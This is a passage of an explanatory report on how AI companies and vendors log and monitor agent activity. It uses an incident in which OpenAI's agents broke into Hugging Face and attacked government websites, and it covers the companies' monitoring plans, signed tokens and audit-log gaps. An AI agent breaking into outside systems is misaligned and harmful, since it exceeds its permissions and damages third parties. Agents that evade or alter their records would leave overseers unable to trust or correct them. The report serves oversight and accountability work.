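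A review's scope also limits what it finds. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators of the Hugging Face break-in from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies. According to The Straits Times, the incident prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to search for similar behaviour by their own agents, and they found it. They may have had records of it for some time.

Outsiders found many of the OpenAI cases first. Transluce, a research lab, found signs of agents on several government websites, including a failed attack on a US Department of Education website. It couldn't be certain that all of this activity came from OpenAI's agents. A website's log can show that an agent visited, but often not whose agent it was. The AI company's log can fill that gap but may not show what happened on the website, so someone has to compare the two logs to establish both.

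OpenAI responded that much of what Transluce described overlapped with cases already under investigation. If OpenAI published a list of the cases it had found independently, outsiders could use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many cases neither OpenAI nor Transluce had found, a method called capture-recapture. The estimate would probably be too low, because both organizations are more likely to notice conspicuous cases.

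These reviews also give companies that train and test new models a good reason to keep reasoning text for longer than the 30 days suggested earlier. Thirty days may suit an ordinary operator, but under that rule OpenAI would have deleted the reasoning from May and most of June before it understood what had happened in July.

### What OpenAI plans to record

OpenAI's plans respond to several of these failures. They mainly concern its own research systems, not the products its customers use.

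| Plan | Problem it could reduce |
|---|---|
| The same basic monitoring of identities, networks and administrative actions in all research environments | Parts of the company that produce few or no events |
| Sensors on individual machines | Actions that a transcript leaves out or misrepresents |
| Decoys, and programs that regularly test the controls | Controls that stop working without anyone noticing |
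| Automated monitoring of reasoning and tool calls, eventually wherever a model has tools | Records that nobody reads |
| Alerts to staff on call day and night | Warnings that reach the wrong people |
| Tools for stopping tests across the whole company | Alerts that people see but can't act on quickly |

OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning text during training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its most capable class of models, called Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising an alert. If the alert is among the most severe and responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity.

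OpenAI also says it is improving how it collects and monitors security logs, but it doesn't give a date or a measure of success. Its technical report also doesn't set a target for the share of actions that should be logged. The automated tests are meant to check whether controls work, but they could also reveal missing events if OpenAI looked for each test action in its logs. The report doesn't mention doing this.

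### Anthropic's central records and signed tokens

Anthropic has a broader logging goal, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. By 1 January 2027, it wants to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The goal was still open on 19 October 2026. Anthropic's list of updates had twelve entries by then, including one on its retention review but none on this goal, so outsiders couldn't tell how much progress the company had made.

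The public version of the goal doesn't define "critical" or explain how Anthropic will decide that the records are comprehensive. These omissions matter because a company can make its log look more complete by narrowing the scope. Anthropic removes some details from the public version for security reasons. Its board, all full-time employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, receive the full version and may know more about the scope.

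Central records would have helped with some of the problems at OpenAI, because an investigator could have compared the sighting in May with the alert in June without knowing which team held each record. Using AI to search the records makes sense at this scale, although the errors by METR's analysis agents suggest that people should check a sample of the results. A central store is also an attractive target, so the agents whose actions it records should not be able to change it.

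In October, Anthropic reported that it had started signing all of its internal token traffic, the text fragments that go into and come out of its models. The signing is part of a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The signatures had already revealed one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign.

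The check found a real fault as well as one introduced for a test, which is a good sign. But Anthropic doesn't report how much traffic it signed or how many deliberate changes it tried, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate. Signing also can't reveal a tool call whose event never reached the central store.

### What customers can get

Customers can't see most of these internal records. Those who use a vendor's product depend on the events the vendor chooses to provide. Those who run an open-source harness have to add an outside record themselves, because none of the sixteen frameworks Dai and colleagues examined keeps one.

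Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all offer business customers an interface for audit events, but it may not cover all of a vendor's products. When Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, it left Cowork's activity out of its audit logs. Any update can add or remove such exclusions, so customers should check the vendor's current documentation, note the date, and test which events arrive.

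The known limits of Microsoft's interfaces suggest what to look for with any vendor:

| Property | Example from Microsoft | A test for any vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Defender's monitoring of agents leaves out Microsoft 365 Copilot | Run a task with a unique marker in every product that employees use |
| Content or metadata | A record of a prompt can arrive without its text | Compare every field with what the tester did |
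| Push or pull | Collectors fetch events from the Office 365 interface | Stop the collector for a day and check that it catches up |
| Delay | The first events can take up to 12 hours to become available | Record when each test event happened and when it arrived |
| Retention | Collectors have been able to go back seven days | Try to fetch an old test event just before and just after the stated limit |
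| Completeness | Events listed in the documentation for Copilot Studio were missing from the log | Repeat the tests after each update, and compare the log with bills and other records |

A vendor's list of event types covers only what the vendor intends to log. To promise completeness, the vendor would have to state what share of the listed actions it will log, how soon, and what it will do if events are missing. Customers could ask for these terms in their contracts. They could also ask for a duty to report known gaps, since Microsoft had no plans to tell customers about the Copilot fault of 2025.

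Customers also need to know where an agent ran, because the relevant log may belong to a third company. In July, Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, discovered that a mistake in its own environment had given OpenAI's models internet access. OpenAI learned of this from Irregular on 29 July. An organisation that lets a contractor run its agents should arrange in advance who keeps the records and who will search them after an incident.

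### What outsiders can check

Most of the information about logging inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI's monitors now run on every required workload, that Anthropic signs all of its internal token traffic, or that either company has found every incident in its older logs. They can sometimes check whether an incident affected their own systems. Hugging Face had its own logs of the break-in, and the Department of Education checked its systems after Transluce's report and found no impact.

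The investigation by METR and Redwood Research went further than most outside reviews. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read unredacted transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment except computing credits. But OpenAI set the scope, ran the searches that produced the data, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved or get data directly from OpenAI's systems. They also didn't check OpenAI's technical report, which they hadn't seen before publication.

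METR wants future investigators to have more access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. To judge whether the records are complete, investigators would also need to write their own searches and compare the results with records from another part of the company.

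Anthropic has committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company and giving them deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such access. An evaluator with this access could have an agent perform 300 harmless actions, at times and in places the logging team doesn't know, and count how many appear in the central records.
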